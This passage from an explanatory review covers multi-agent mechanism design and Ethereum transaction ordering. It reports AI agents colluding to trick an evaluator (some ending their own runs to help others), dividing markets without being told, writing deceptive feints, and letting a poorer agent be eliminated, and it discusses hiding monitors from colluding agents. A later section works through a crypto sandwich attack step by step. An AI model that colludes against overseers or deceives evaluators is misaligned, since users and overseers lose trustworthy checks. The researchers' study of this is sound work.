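Whether a designer should want agents to see more of each other depends on who benefits when the agents cooperate. In a marketplace where agents share resources, cooperation is the goal, so the designer would want to be above the threshold. Duclaux and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which AI systems are supposed to report each other's misconduct. They cite reports of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others.

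Hiding one player from the other is enough to prevent collusion in the disk game. Duclaux and colleagues' proof shows that a player whose deviations can't be detected must be playing a best response in any pure equilibrium, which here means defecting. The other player's best response is then to defect too. A designer could therefore let a monitoring agent read the agents it checks, provided they can't tell how it will behave.

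Limiting visibility is an imperfect defense, though. Even if the designer sets the transparency, the agents' owners set the caution, and at caution 0.5, syntactic signals supported full cooperation at a transparency of only 0.07. Agents may also show each other more than the designer intended, for example by publishing a side contract.

Current language models may not need even that much information to cooperate. According to the theorem, cooperation is unstable when agents learn nothing about each other's behavior, but several of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated because of a number that supposedly came from coin tosses. Hiding the code wouldn't stop such models from colluding if they merely believed they were alike. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could collude against users or third parties, and that somebody could use fabricated similarity scores to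 manipulate deployed agents.

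## Experiments with language-model agents under public rules

The theorems about DUPOC and mediators apply to programs that follow a fixed procedure, which language models do not. But language models can read almost any rule written in English or code, so researchers can put the same models under different rules and measure what changes.

### Models that write programs for each other to read

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tests whether models can tell from a program's code what it will do. The researchers asked twelve models whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best. It was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% after they scrambled every name in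 the code.

An agent that relied on o4-mini's reading would misjudge at least one program in nine. DUPOC never cooperates on a mistaken prediction, because it acts only on proofs. The test is also easier than DUPOC's problem, because the test's opponent is fixed and doesn't read anyone's code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2, an openly available model, write programs to play against each other. At each of the ten stages in a match, both models wrote a plan in English and turned it into a Python program. Each program received the other's code as input, and the two programs played ten rounds. Before writing its next program, each model could study the other's previous program and the results so far.

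The experiments used two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 5 and the other player got 0. In the Coin Game, two players moved around a grid picking up colored coins, and a player lost two points whenever the opponent took a coin of that player's color. Each model received one of three instructions: maximize your score, maximize it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or maximize it using deception where that helps.

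Only the models that the researchers told to deceive wrote feints (programs designed mostly to mislead whoever reads them) with any frequency. These models also made the most attempts to exploit weaknesses in the other program, but they did not earn substantially more than their opponents. GPT-4o classified the programs using both the code and each model's English plan, so it could spot a feint that an opponent reading only the code might have missed.

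Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested which instruction would spread by simulating a population in which types that earn more than average become more common. In the Coin Game, the models that simply maximized their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative type or the deceptive one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but that term is too strong because the simulation compares only three instructions given to one model, not every program a player could submit.

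Reading code also mattered less than the setup suggests. The programs inspected their opponents' code most at the first stage, and afterwards relied mainly on the history of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became shorter and simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Tit-for-tat works without access to anyone's code, so much of the cooperation may have come from repeated play. A game played only once would test the theory of program equilibrium more cleanly.

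### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared repeated play with three other mechanisms. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and a small Qwen model. The models played four games in which all players gain if they all cooperate, but each is tempted not to. These included the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the one who names the lower price earns a bonus. Every model had instructions to maximize its own points.

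With no mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in a three-player game about paying for a public good, where it mostly defected too. The mechanisms worked like this:

- In repetition, the same players meet again with an 80% chance after each round, and they see what happened in the last three rounds.
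- In reputation, players get new partners each round and see each partner's record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- In mediation, each model proposes a mediator, the models vote on the proposals, and each then decides whether to delegate to the winner.
- In contracting, the models propose and vote on payments between players that depend on what each one does, and then accept or reject the winning contract.

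The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated users gradually switching to whichever models earned more.

| | All six models | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | After users switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
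| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.28 | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.15 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

(A model can score above 1 under contracts because other players pay it.)

In theory, all these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation between rational players, but universal defection is also stable under all of them. The large differences in the table therefore reflect how well the models handled each mechanism. GPT-4o sometimes recognized that delegating was its best choice but picked at random to "stay unpredictable". Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.56 under contracts, where it was sometimes too generous to models that defected.

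When models could see their partners' reputations, they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Giving the models fuller records made the results worse, although in theory the extra information helps players see whether a past defection was a justified punishment.

The models designed their own mediators and contracts, so the scores partly measure their design skill. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about trust, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made delegating an equilibrium. The rate was about a fifth lower in the other two games. A platform could skip the design step by supplying one good mediator, but GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to the winning proposal.

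The last column is encouraging, but it comes from a calculation based on past matches that assumes users choose only among these six models and care only about points. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any particular pair.

### A written ban and an enforced one

Sometimes the designer wants to stop agents from cooperating at customers' expense. In 2024, Lin and colleagues had language models run two firms and decide how much of two goods each firm would produce. The more of a good the firms produced in total, the lower its price. Nobody told the models to collude and they could not communicate, but they divided the market, with each firm concentrating on one good.

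In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of market under three regimes. The first had no rule against collusion. The second added a fixed text to each firm's prompt that prohibited collusion and market division. The third added enforcement through a governance graph. They ran each regime 90 times, with 15 runs for each of the six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including each model against itself.

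A governance graph is a published diagram of the standings a participant can have and the permitted moves between them. Here a firm can be active, warned, fined, suspended or credited, the last being a short recovery stage. The graph is part of a rulebook that also specifies the penalties and what triggers them. The institution publishes this rulebook before the firms make any decision, with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. Each round then runs as follows:

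1. Each firm receives a notice in its prompt, which summarizes what the institution monitors, the firm's current standing, the possible penalties and how to recover.
2. The firms choose their quantities.
3. A detection program checks the public market data for four signs of collusion: firms changing their output together, firms keeping their outputs unusually similar, one firm dominating a good, and firms specializing. It contains no language model, only fixed thresholds. If the data cross them, it opens a case and attaches the evidence.
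4. The rulebook matches the case and the firm's standing to a move on the graph, such as from active to warned.
5. An enforcement program checks that the graph permits this move and that any waiting period is over. It then makes the move, applies the penalty and adds an entry to a permanent log.
6. The market sets prices and pays out profits, and old sanctions and credits expire on schedule.

A warning costs nothing. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit as violations continue, with a minimum of 200 simulated dollars. A suspended firm can't produce at all for several rounds. A firm earns a credit after two rounds of improvement in the market, and it can spend the credit to lower its fine by one level. Apart from suspension, the institution never changes the quantities a firm has chosen. It relies on making collusion unprofitable, which requires

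> pS ≥ Δπ

where Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, p is the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction, and S is the expected cost of that sanction. If collusion adds 300 per round and the institution catches it a quarter of the time, the sanction has to cost at least 1,200.

A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), describes the graph as adding an "or else" to a norm. The written ban is a norm in this sense because it prohibits certain conduct by firms without attaching a consequence.

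| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion level (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs at level 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs at level 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The levels measure how far specialization and concentration exceed what two competing firms would produce. A run counts as severe if, for example, specialization is more than 150% above that benchmark. The enforced graph reduced the average level in all six pairings. The written ban had mixed effects. It lowered the average level from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini played itself.

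The institution sanctioned firms in 81 of the 90 runs, so the large reduction didn't come from firms reading the rules and complying from the start. Across all 90 runs, the institution issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. In the runs with sanctions, the first took effect around round five on average.

A more serious problem is that the institution punishes specialization and concentration, and the collusion level measures the same two behaviors. A firm could avoid both and still keep output low and prices high. Total profit fell by about 16%, which suggests more competition, but fines account for part of that fall, so the prices customers paid would be better evidence. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. A harder test would be to give the firms the exact thresholds and check whether they stay just below them.

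Besides facing enforcement, firms under the graph received new feedback every round, including advice on how to recover, while firms under the ban saw the same text each time. So notices without fines might have achieved some of the reduction.

### Changing one rule at a time

A governance graph combines detectors, notices, fines and credits, so it is hard to tell which of them changed the agents' behavior. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) proposes changing only the part of the prompt that states one rule, while keeping the agents, their goals, the task and what they can observe the same. Any change in the group's behavior can then be attributed to that rule.

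Chen tried the method on rules about who suffers when a group fails. Three agents share 12 units of resources. In each of up to three rounds, they decide how much to put into a common fund. If the fund reaches its target, the game ends and the remaining agents survive. If it doesn't, a rule determines who drops out. If the fund is still short after the last round, all remaining agents drop out. In a real deployment, dropping out might correspond to somebody shutting an agent down. Each agent's goal, set in its prompt, is to survive and become the richest.

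Chen combined 19 ways of dividing the resources with 12 targets to make 228 situations, and tested five rules on seven models in a total of 33,924 games. The table shows the average percentage of agents eliminated for four of the models.

| Who drops out after a failed round | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1 nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the end, then everyone | 41 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
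| One agent at random | 16 | 40 | 9 | 21 |
| One agent chosen by vote | 18 | 76 | 8 | 47 |
| The poorest | 48 | 71 | 15 | 46 |
| The richest | 9 | 37 | 22 | 58 |

For every model, the gap between the best and worst rule was at least 22 percentage points, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 it was 58. But the best rule differed between models. A designer who had tested only Gemini 3 Pro would have chosen the rule that eliminates the richest agent, which was the worst of the five rules for Claude Haiku 4.5.

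Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any of the 228 situations. The rule can give richer agents a reason to contribute nothing at first. Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. If nobody contributes in the first round, the rule eliminates the agent with 1 unit, and the other two still have 11 units, enough to save themselves. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they were contributing nothing so that the poorest agent would stay poorest. Depending on the model, the rule eliminated a poorest agent in 30% to 87% of games.

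Chen then removed the sentence that says which agent the rule targets, leaving the rule unchanged. In a one-round version with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent's elimination rate fell from 81% to 22%, and average contributions rose from 29% to 129% of the target. Over three rounds the effect on elimination was much weaker (65% without the sentence, 87% with it), because the agents saw who dropped out and worked out the hidden rule.

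Chen concludes that naming the target drives the exploitation, since the payoffs were the same with or without the sentence that named it. However, that sentence also told the richer agents that they were safe. Without it, any agent might be the target, which gives them all a good reason to contribute even if naming has no effect of its own. The experiment therefore shows what happens when agents know this rule, but it can't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of singling out one agent. Hiding the richest-first rule increased eliminations by 29 percentage points over three rounds, because the richest agents no longer knew that they needed to act.

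### Telling traders which model they face

In the simulations of partial visibility, agents cooperated more easily when they could see more of each other. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) tested a disclosure rule in a market where agents hire each other, and found that the extra information did not make cooperation easier.

The market has 25 agents built on five inexpensive models, including GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent has one of five skills, such as coding or data science. Agents receive tasks that they must contract out, and other agents bid by submitting a price and a short proposal. The winner does the task, which is a real exercise from one of three benchmarks. The buyer inspects the result and decides how much to pay, from half the bid to the full amount. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the wealthiest.

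With trade, each completed task yielded 1.58 times as much value after computing costs as when agents did their own tasks. But buyers underpaid for 14% of adequate work, and prompting agents to be honest or collaborative didn't consistently reduce such disputes.

In one variant, Liu and colleagues told each agent which model family it was dealing with. Trade between families fell sharply because agents preferred their own family, and this was the largest effect of any change they tested. Neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved, though a designer might have expected disclosure to improve accountability. Liu and colleagues don't report that disclosure reduced either one, so the harm was a narrower range of trading partners. That could matter more in a market where one family is much better than the others at some kind of work.

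An agent's family name is a poor guide to its behavior, such as whether it will pay its bills. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in other simulated markets, where too little information can prevent worthwhile trades but more detail can intensify the fight over dividing the gains.

Liu and colleagues also replaced agents six times as fast to see whether stronger competition would help. The faster replacement made both quality and wealth considerably worse.

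### Agents in government roles

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) gave models official roles in simulated governments and looked for abuses of power. Each government has between 21 and 28 agents, which act as ministries, courts, central banks and other institutions, and follows one of three templates. The "communist" template concentrates executive power and plans the economy centrally, the "socialist" one has an elected parliament and a mixed economy, and the "federal" one separates the branches of government. S P and Kumaraguru stress that none of the templates represents a real country.

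Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the transcripts and flagged abuses. The table shows the percentage of runs with at least one instance of what S P and Kumaraguru call core corruption, which includes bribery, fraud and favoritism.

| | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75 | 30 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90 | 80 | 70 |
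| Qwen3.5 4B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 | 80 | 100 |

S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government affects corruption more than the choice of model does, except for models that fail almost every time, but their numbers don't really support this. Even without Qwen3.5 4B, which failed in every run, rates under the socialist template range from 0% to 80% across models, while no single model varies by more than 60 points across templates.

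The samples are also small, at 8 to 12 runs per figure. If a model shows no corruption in ten runs, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 31%. The judge is reasonably accurate. When S P and Kumaraguru compared it with human reviewers on 200 passages, the reviewers considered 82% of the passages it flagged corrupt, and it flagged 74% of those the reviewers identified.

The templates also differ in many ways, including the number of agents, their roles and the economic system. When S P and Kumaraguru removed the political labels for GPT-5 mini, they saw broadly the same failures, so the labels alone don't explain the result. But a designer who wanted less corruption couldn't tell from this experiment whether to add a court, remove a ministry or change how the central bank works. Chen's method of changing one rule at a time would be more useful for that decision.

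### How far the results reach

There is good evidence that rules can change a group's behavior when the agents stay the same. Chen's experiment tests this most directly, and *Artificial Institutions* (2026) also reports that rules altered collective outcomes while preferences, payoff instructions and agent identities stayed fixed. There is much less evidence about which rules a designer should choose, because the best rule in Chen's games depends on the model.

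The payoffs in these experiments were points or simulated money, so the models had nothing real to lose. Researchers usually told them to maximize a score, which may make them more ruthless than an agent that also has to follow its owner's other instructions. But nobody spent weeks looking for loopholes the models could use. Tewolde and colleagues leave the study of agents specially trained or equipped for the game to future work. Such agents would probably find more ways around a published rule than the standard models did.

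Prompt wording is harder to rule out as a cause, because a model learns the rule from its prompt, so changing the rule also changes the wording. Chen checked this with GPT-5.1 by rewriting the prompt under the poorest-first rule. Neutral wording only slightly reduced how often the rule eliminated a poorest agent, from 87% to 84%, while a cooperative goal reduced it to 68%. Under every wording, eliminating the poorest still led to more deaths than eliminating the richest. This is some evidence that wording did not cause the difference, but the check covered only one model and 17 situations.

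Newer versions have replaced the models in these experiments, several of which were small and cheap. It is unclear how further progress will change the results. The newer models in *CoopEval* used mediators far better than GPT-4o did. But in Chen's games, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 sacrificed a poorest agent in 87% and 86% of games under the poorest-first rule, compared with 30% for GPT-4.1 nano. Better strategic reasoning seems to help agents both use good rules and exploit bad ones. Chen recommends repeating the tests whenever the model, prompt, resources or rule changes.

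A second team has replicated one of these findings. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested newer models for the market division that Lin and colleagues had observed, and found strong or severe collusion in 71% of runs without a rule. The evidence that the governance graph helps comes from the team that designed it. S P and Kumaraguru used a single simulation framework, whose game master decides how events unfold, and they say this may have affected their results. They have written a version for another framework but don't yet report comparable runs from it.

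*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes a broader program of such experiments, comparing matched populations of AI research agents under different rules. It also warns designers not to assume that principles from human institutions will work for AI agents. In the reputation experiments in *CoopEval*, for example, fuller records of past conduct made the models less cooperative.

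## How automated traders profit from public transaction ordering

On blockchains, people look for loopholes for a living, whereas nobody spent weeks looking for them in the experiments with language models. These people, called searchers, run trading bots that profit from other users' transactions within seconds of seeing them.

A bot can see each trade in Ethereum's public queue before it happens and use the exchanges' published pricing formulas to calculate how the trade will move the price. Whoever assembles the next block usually puts higher-paying transactions first, so the bot can pay to place its own transaction just before or after the trade.

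*There Will Be Spam* (Pahari, Messias and Torres, 2026) lists three common ways to obtain maximal extractable value (MEV), the profit from controlling which transactions a block contains and their order. Arbitrage exploits price differences between exchanges, liquidation closes loans whose collateral has lost value, and sandwiching places trades just before and after a user's order.

### A sandwich, step by step

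Suppose an exchange contract, or pool, holds 1,000 units of currency X and 1,000 of currency Y. It charges no fee and keeps the product of its two reserves at 1,000,000. When the pool holds x and y, someone who sells it d units of X receives this much Y:

> y × d / (x + d)

A user who sells 100 X to the untouched pool gets 1,000 × 100 / 1,100, or 90.9 Y.

Now suppose a bot sees this order in the queue and pays for the block to contain three transactions in this order:

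1. The bot sells 50 X and receives 47.6 Y. The pool now holds 1,050 X and 952.4 Y, so X is cheaper than before.
2. The user sells 100 X and receives 82.8 Y. The pool now holds 1,150 X and 869.6 Y.
3. The bot sells its 47.6 Y and receives 59.7 X.

The bot gains 9.7 X, and the user gets 8.1 Y less than if they had traded alone. The bot doesn't need to know what X is worth, because its profit depends entirely on the order of the trades. If both of its trades came before the user's, or both came after, it would just get its 50 X back.

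Exchanges let users set a minimum amount to receive, and the trade fails if the pool would pay less. A bot can then push the price only until the user gets exactly that minimum.

| User's minimum | Bot's first sale | User receives | Bot gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 X (or more) | 23.8 Y | 75.6 X |
| 82.8 Y | 50 X | 82.8 Y | 9.7 X |
| 90 Y | 5.3 X | 90 Y | 1.1 X |

A minimum of 90 Y caps the user's loss at 0.9 Y, and the bot's gain of 1.1 X may be too small to justify paying for a place in the block. But a tight limit makes the trade fail more often, because other people's ordinary trades also move the price. The user pays a transaction fee even when the trade fails.

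In May 2026, a bot called JaredFromSubway.eth sandwiched Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, as he sold some tokens. According to Protos' *JaredFromSubway.eth sandwich attacked Vitalik Buterin*, he had set the minimum he would accept for them to zero. He received a little under $5, and the bot made nothing after fees.

### The case for arbitrage and liquidation

Suppose that X and Y trade one for one everywhere else. After the user sells 100 X without a sandwich, the pool holds 1,100 X and 909.1 Y, so X is too cheap there. A bot can buy 100 X from the pool for 90.9 Y, sell them elsewhere for 100 Y and keep 9.1 Y. The bot's purchase returns the pool to 1,000 of each currency, so the next user who sells X gets a better price.

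A trade placed right after a user's, like this one, is called a backrun. It doesn't change what the user receives, though the bot's 9.1 Y is exactly what the user lost by selling so much to a small pool.

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) explains why pools need arbitrage. The formula does not take prices elsewhere into account, so only constant trading by arbitrageurs keeps the pool's price in line with the market. When the outside price moves first, bots buy from the pool at the old price, and the people who supply the pool's reserves lose money.

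Liquidation has a similar justification. Suppose a borrower owes 100 to a lending contract and has deposited ether worth 150 as collateral. The price of ether falls until the collateral is worth 115. The contract now lets anyone repay 50 of the debt in return for collateral worth 55, so a bot gains 5 at the borrower's expense. The contract can't run until somebody calls it, so lenders depend on outsiders to close risky loans before the collateral is worth less than the debt, and the discount pays outsiders to do this.

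There is no comparable argument for sandwiches, since the user's trade would have gone through at a better price without the bot.

### The first measurements

Daian and colleagues introduced the term "miner extractable value" when miners, who competed for blocks by doing computation, chose the order of Ethereum's transactions. They used six modified Ethereum computers around the world to record bots' transactions for nine months, capturing each transaction before it reached a block. They found that bots had taken more than $6 million, counting only trades that were certain to bring in revenue on a limited set of exchanges. They had described the opportunity in a 2017 blog post, and most of the profitable bots appeared shortly afterwards.

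Bots that spotted the same opportunity bid against each other for the earlier place in the block. In November 2018, somebody apparently mistyped an order and offered about ten times the market price for an obscure token, which gave bots a chance to make around $267. Two bots each raised their bids more than 40 times in about 13 seconds. The next block included the bids they had reached after about five seconds. The winner paid a fee of about $5, and the loser also paid for its failed attempt.

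Over time, more of the bots' raises were 12.5%, the smallest increase that the most common Ethereum software accepted. Daian and colleagues show that two bots can sustain an equilibrium in which they take turns making minimum raises, and each threatens to bid away the whole profit if the other deviates. Such bots would be colluding at the miners' expense without a contract or private communication. The minimum raises are only suggestive evidence of collusion, because a bot trying to outbid its rival cheaply would also make them.

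Their more serious warning was that arbitrage profits could undermine consensus, the process by which the network agrees on a single history. One block contained an arbitrage worth 101.6 ether, while the standard reward for producing a block was 3 ether. A miner could therefore earn more by replacing a block like this than by adding the next one.

Miners might even rewrite past blocks. Suppose people trade a million tokens at $1 each one day, and the price then rises to $3. A miner who rewrote that day could buy all those tokens at $1 and gain $2 million. Daian and colleagues cited an estimate that renting enough computing power to rewrite a day would cost about $1.78 million. They didn't report any attack of this kind, and the estimate no longer applies because Ethereum replaced miners with validators in September 2022.

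They also predicted, roughly correctly, that sealed bids would become normal under such a system, since bots would know in advance who would produce the next block and when.

### How much bots extract now, and who receives it

Most validators now get their blocks from specialists called builders. A searcher sends a builder a sealed tip and a bundle, which is a set of transactions in a fixed order. The builder assembles a block and bids to have a validator use it.

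*Open vs. Sealed* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2.2 million such transactions on Ethereum from September 2024 to August 2025, using the libmev dataset. It defines extracted value as the tip plus the profit the searcher kept. The tips in the table come from a companion paper by the same team, *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* (2026).

| | Transactions | Value extracted | Tips to builders |
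|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiches | 890,967 | $66.5 million | $57.8 million |
| Arbitrage not aimed at one user's trade | 915,194 | $52.6 million | $18.3 million |
| Backruns | 405,701 | $28.2 million | $18.3 million |
| Liquidations | 4,759 | $21.2 million | $7.0 million |
| Total | 2,216,621 | $168.5 million | $101.3 million |

The average sandwich bot paid 95% of what it extracted as a tip. Many bots can see the same order and do the same calculation, so they outbid each other until little profit is left. For arbitrage not aimed at one user's trade, the average tip was 67%. Weighted by dollars, the shares were 87% and 35%, so bots kept a larger share of the value from larger opportunities. The median transaction extracted about $3, while the top 1% accounted for 68% of the total value.

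Builders therefore received about 60% of the money. Five of them handled more than 90% of the transactions, and two, Titan and beaverbuild, handled about 86%. Builders probably passed most of their share on to validators, because the leading builders' profit margins ranged from slightly below zero to just over 5% of a block's value in research that Adadurov and colleagues cite.

Builders can also read the bundles they receive. The companion paper points out that nothing in Ethereum's protocol stops a builder from copying the winning trade and keeping all the profit. Adadurov and colleagues estimate that builders could have gained another $49.4 million this way. They didn't observe builders doing it, and the estimate relies on their assumption that tips on the most valuable trades indicate how much of a trade a builder could copy.

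The $168.5 million leaves out arbitrage between blockchain exchanges and crypto exchanges run by companies. Only one side of each trade appears on the blockchain, so researchers have to infer the other. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) estimates that 19 searchers extracted $233.8 million in 7.2 million of these trades, and that three of them took about three-quarters of it. The two totals cover different periods, so they can't simply be added. *Where Does MEV Really Come From?* (2026) uses a model of price movements to find that profits from this arbitrage are comparable to all the MEV that others have measured, and suggests that the usual detection rules miss some trades. The full amount on Ethereum may therefore be around twice the libmev figure.

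CoinTurk's *Ethereum’da 7,5 milyon dolarlık şaşırtan kayıp! Bu saldırının arkasında ne var?* cites research that found 60,000 to 90,000 sandwich attacks a month, about 70% of them by a single bot, JaredFromSubway.eth. The libmev count, about 74,000 a month, is in the same range.

In June 2026, attackers trapped this bot with 66 fake tokens and pools that looked like profitable opportunities. The bot gave the attackers' contracts permission to move its real tokens. CoinTurk puts the loss at $7.5 million, while *Главный криптопаразит попал в ловушку* (Antipov, 2026) puts it at $15 million. The bot's behavior was evidently predictable enough for outsiders to exploit. An earlier trap for sandwich bots led US prosecutors to charge brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno.

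### How much block space bots use

Rollups are blockchains that process transactions separately and post the results to Ethereum. On rollups such as Base and Optimism, a single operator orders the transactions and there is no public queue, so bots can't see a user's trade before it executes. Instead, they send streams of cheap transactions that check for an arbitrage or liquidation when they run and do nothing if there isn't one.

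Gas is the unit blockchains use to measure a transaction's computing work. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* finds that in the first quarter of 2025, arbitrage bots used 51% of the gas on Base and 55% on Optimism, but about 7% on Arbitrum. All three are rollups. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6–12% of the bots' probes, which are transactions sent to check for a profitable trade, end in a trade on Base and Optimism, and that the bots pay less than a quarter of the fees.

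Pahari and colleagues measured the waste by counting the transactions in every block from September 2023 to July 2025 that did nothing except pay their own fee. These made up less than 3% of transactions on Ethereum, 24% on Optimism and 37% on Base. Bots probing for profit sent 57% of them on Optimism and 68% on Base, or about a seventh of all transactions on Optimism and a quarter on Base. These shares are lower than the gas figures partly because they leave out successful probes and include months before March 2024, when an Ethereum upgrade made rollups much cheaper to use.

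After including the cost of failed attempts, Pahari and colleagues found that most of the arbitrage bots that relied on probing lost money. Probing also burdens other users by raising fees and enlarging the ledger. A complete copy of Base's history takes up 9 terabytes, compared with 3.5 for Ethereum, which is eight years older.

Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* claims that bots consumed almost all the capacity Base added between November 2024 and February 2025, and that two searchers sent more than 80% of the spam. Flashbots was arguing for a new kind of MEV auction as the solution, so it had a reason to stress the problem. Wang and colleagues estimate a lower share, about half of the capacity added through early 2025. They also find that the bots' gas use on Base grew 184-fold between March 2024 and June 2025, while everyone else's grew 11-fold. The bots' gas use fell by 28% between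 October 2025 and February 2026, while Base was raising its minimum fee.

### Reasonable rules that combine badly

Each of the rules behind the sandwich has a sensible purpose, and none favors bots over people. The public queue lets users reach every validator without knowing one. The pricing formula lets people trade at any hour without finding a counterparty. Somebody has to put the transactions in order, and taking the highest fee first treats all users alike.

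The queue and the right to choose the order do little harm in a system that only handles payments. Daian and colleagues note that reordering independent payments on Bitcoin is generally unprofitable, because each has the same effect wherever it falls in the block. On Ethereum, the pricing formula makes a trade's result depend on its place in the order, so the right to choose the order is valuable.

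A designer who tested only the exchange contract would find nothing wrong with it. In the worked example, the product of the reserves is 1,000,000 after every trade, and everyone receives what the formula prescribes. Daian and colleagues criticize security research for studying contracts separately from how the network and its miners handle transactions. A proof that an auction is sound has the same weakness if it leaves out the side contracts that bidders can publish.

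Participants can't easily fix the problem themselves. A searcher who gives up sandwiching leaves the profit to another searcher. A builder who refuses sandwiches has less money to bid for the validator's block, so it tends to lose to builders who accept them.

Changing only one of the rules may just change how the bots operate, as it did on Base and Optimism. Hiding the queue of pending transactions should make sandwich attacks harder, but the pools there still follow their formulas and an early place in the block is still valuable, so the bots search for profitable trades without seeing the queue.

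## Redesigns of transaction ordering and what each one leaves open

*Towards a Theory of Maximal Extractable Value II* (Chitra, 2023) describes two main ways to reduce extractable value. A designer can restrict how validators order transactions, or let people compete for the right to order them. Ethereum and the rollup Arbitrum both use markets for that right. These markets mostly change who receives the profit, so a sandwiched user loses just as much whether the money goes to a bot, a builder or a validator.

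### Selling the block through MEV-Boost

An Ethereum validator can build its own block when its turn comes, but finding the most profitable order takes skill and fast connections. Most validators instead use MEV-Boost, software outside the Ethereum protocol that connects them with builders. CVJ.CH's *Ethereum Glamsterdam Upgrade* put its share at more than 88% of blocks in mid-2026. Ferreira and Parkes (2022), in *Credible Decentralized Exchange Design via Verifiable Sequencing Rules*, describe the steps:

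1. Users and searchers send transactions to a builder, which arranges them into a block.
2. The builder sends the block and a bid to a relay, a go-between that both sides trust.
3. The relay forwards the bid to the validator, along with a digital fingerprint of the block.
4. The validator commits to the highest bid without seeing the block.
5. The relay publishes the block.

Because the validator commits before it sees the transactions, it can't copy the trades in them. The builder sees them and can put them in any order, so sandwich attacks still work. The validator and the builder also depend on the relay, which could steal trades or fail to deliver a block.

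The market has concentrated power over what goes into blocks. Titan and beaverbuild, the two builders that handle most of the bots' trades, also construct most of Ethereum's blocks, according to *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade* (2026), a blog post by BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services. If both refuse a transaction, it may wait a long time, even if nearly every validator would have accepted it. Validators don't see what a builder has left out until they have committed to the block.

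### Moving the sale into the protocol

Ethereum's developers plan to make relays unnecessary. D'Amato, Flaig and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7732*, specify the change (an EIP is an Ethereum Improvement Proposal). Ethereum adds at most one block per slot, which lasts 12 seconds. Under the new rules, each slot would work like this:

1. Builders broadcast signed bids, each with a block's fingerprint and a payment. Every builder has a deposit of at least 1 ether, and the deposit must be large enough to cover the bid.
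2. The validator chooses a bid and publishes a short block that contains the bid but not the transactions.
3. The builder publishes the transactions by the middle of the slot.
4. A random committee of 512 validators votes on whether the transactions arrived in time.
5. The protocol takes the payment from the builder's deposit if the transactions make it onto the blockchain. If they don't, the builder still pays as long as validators with 60% of the slot's stake voted for the short block.

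The validator gets paid even if the builder disappears, and a builder that publishes on time gets its block onto the blockchain, without either having to trust a relay.

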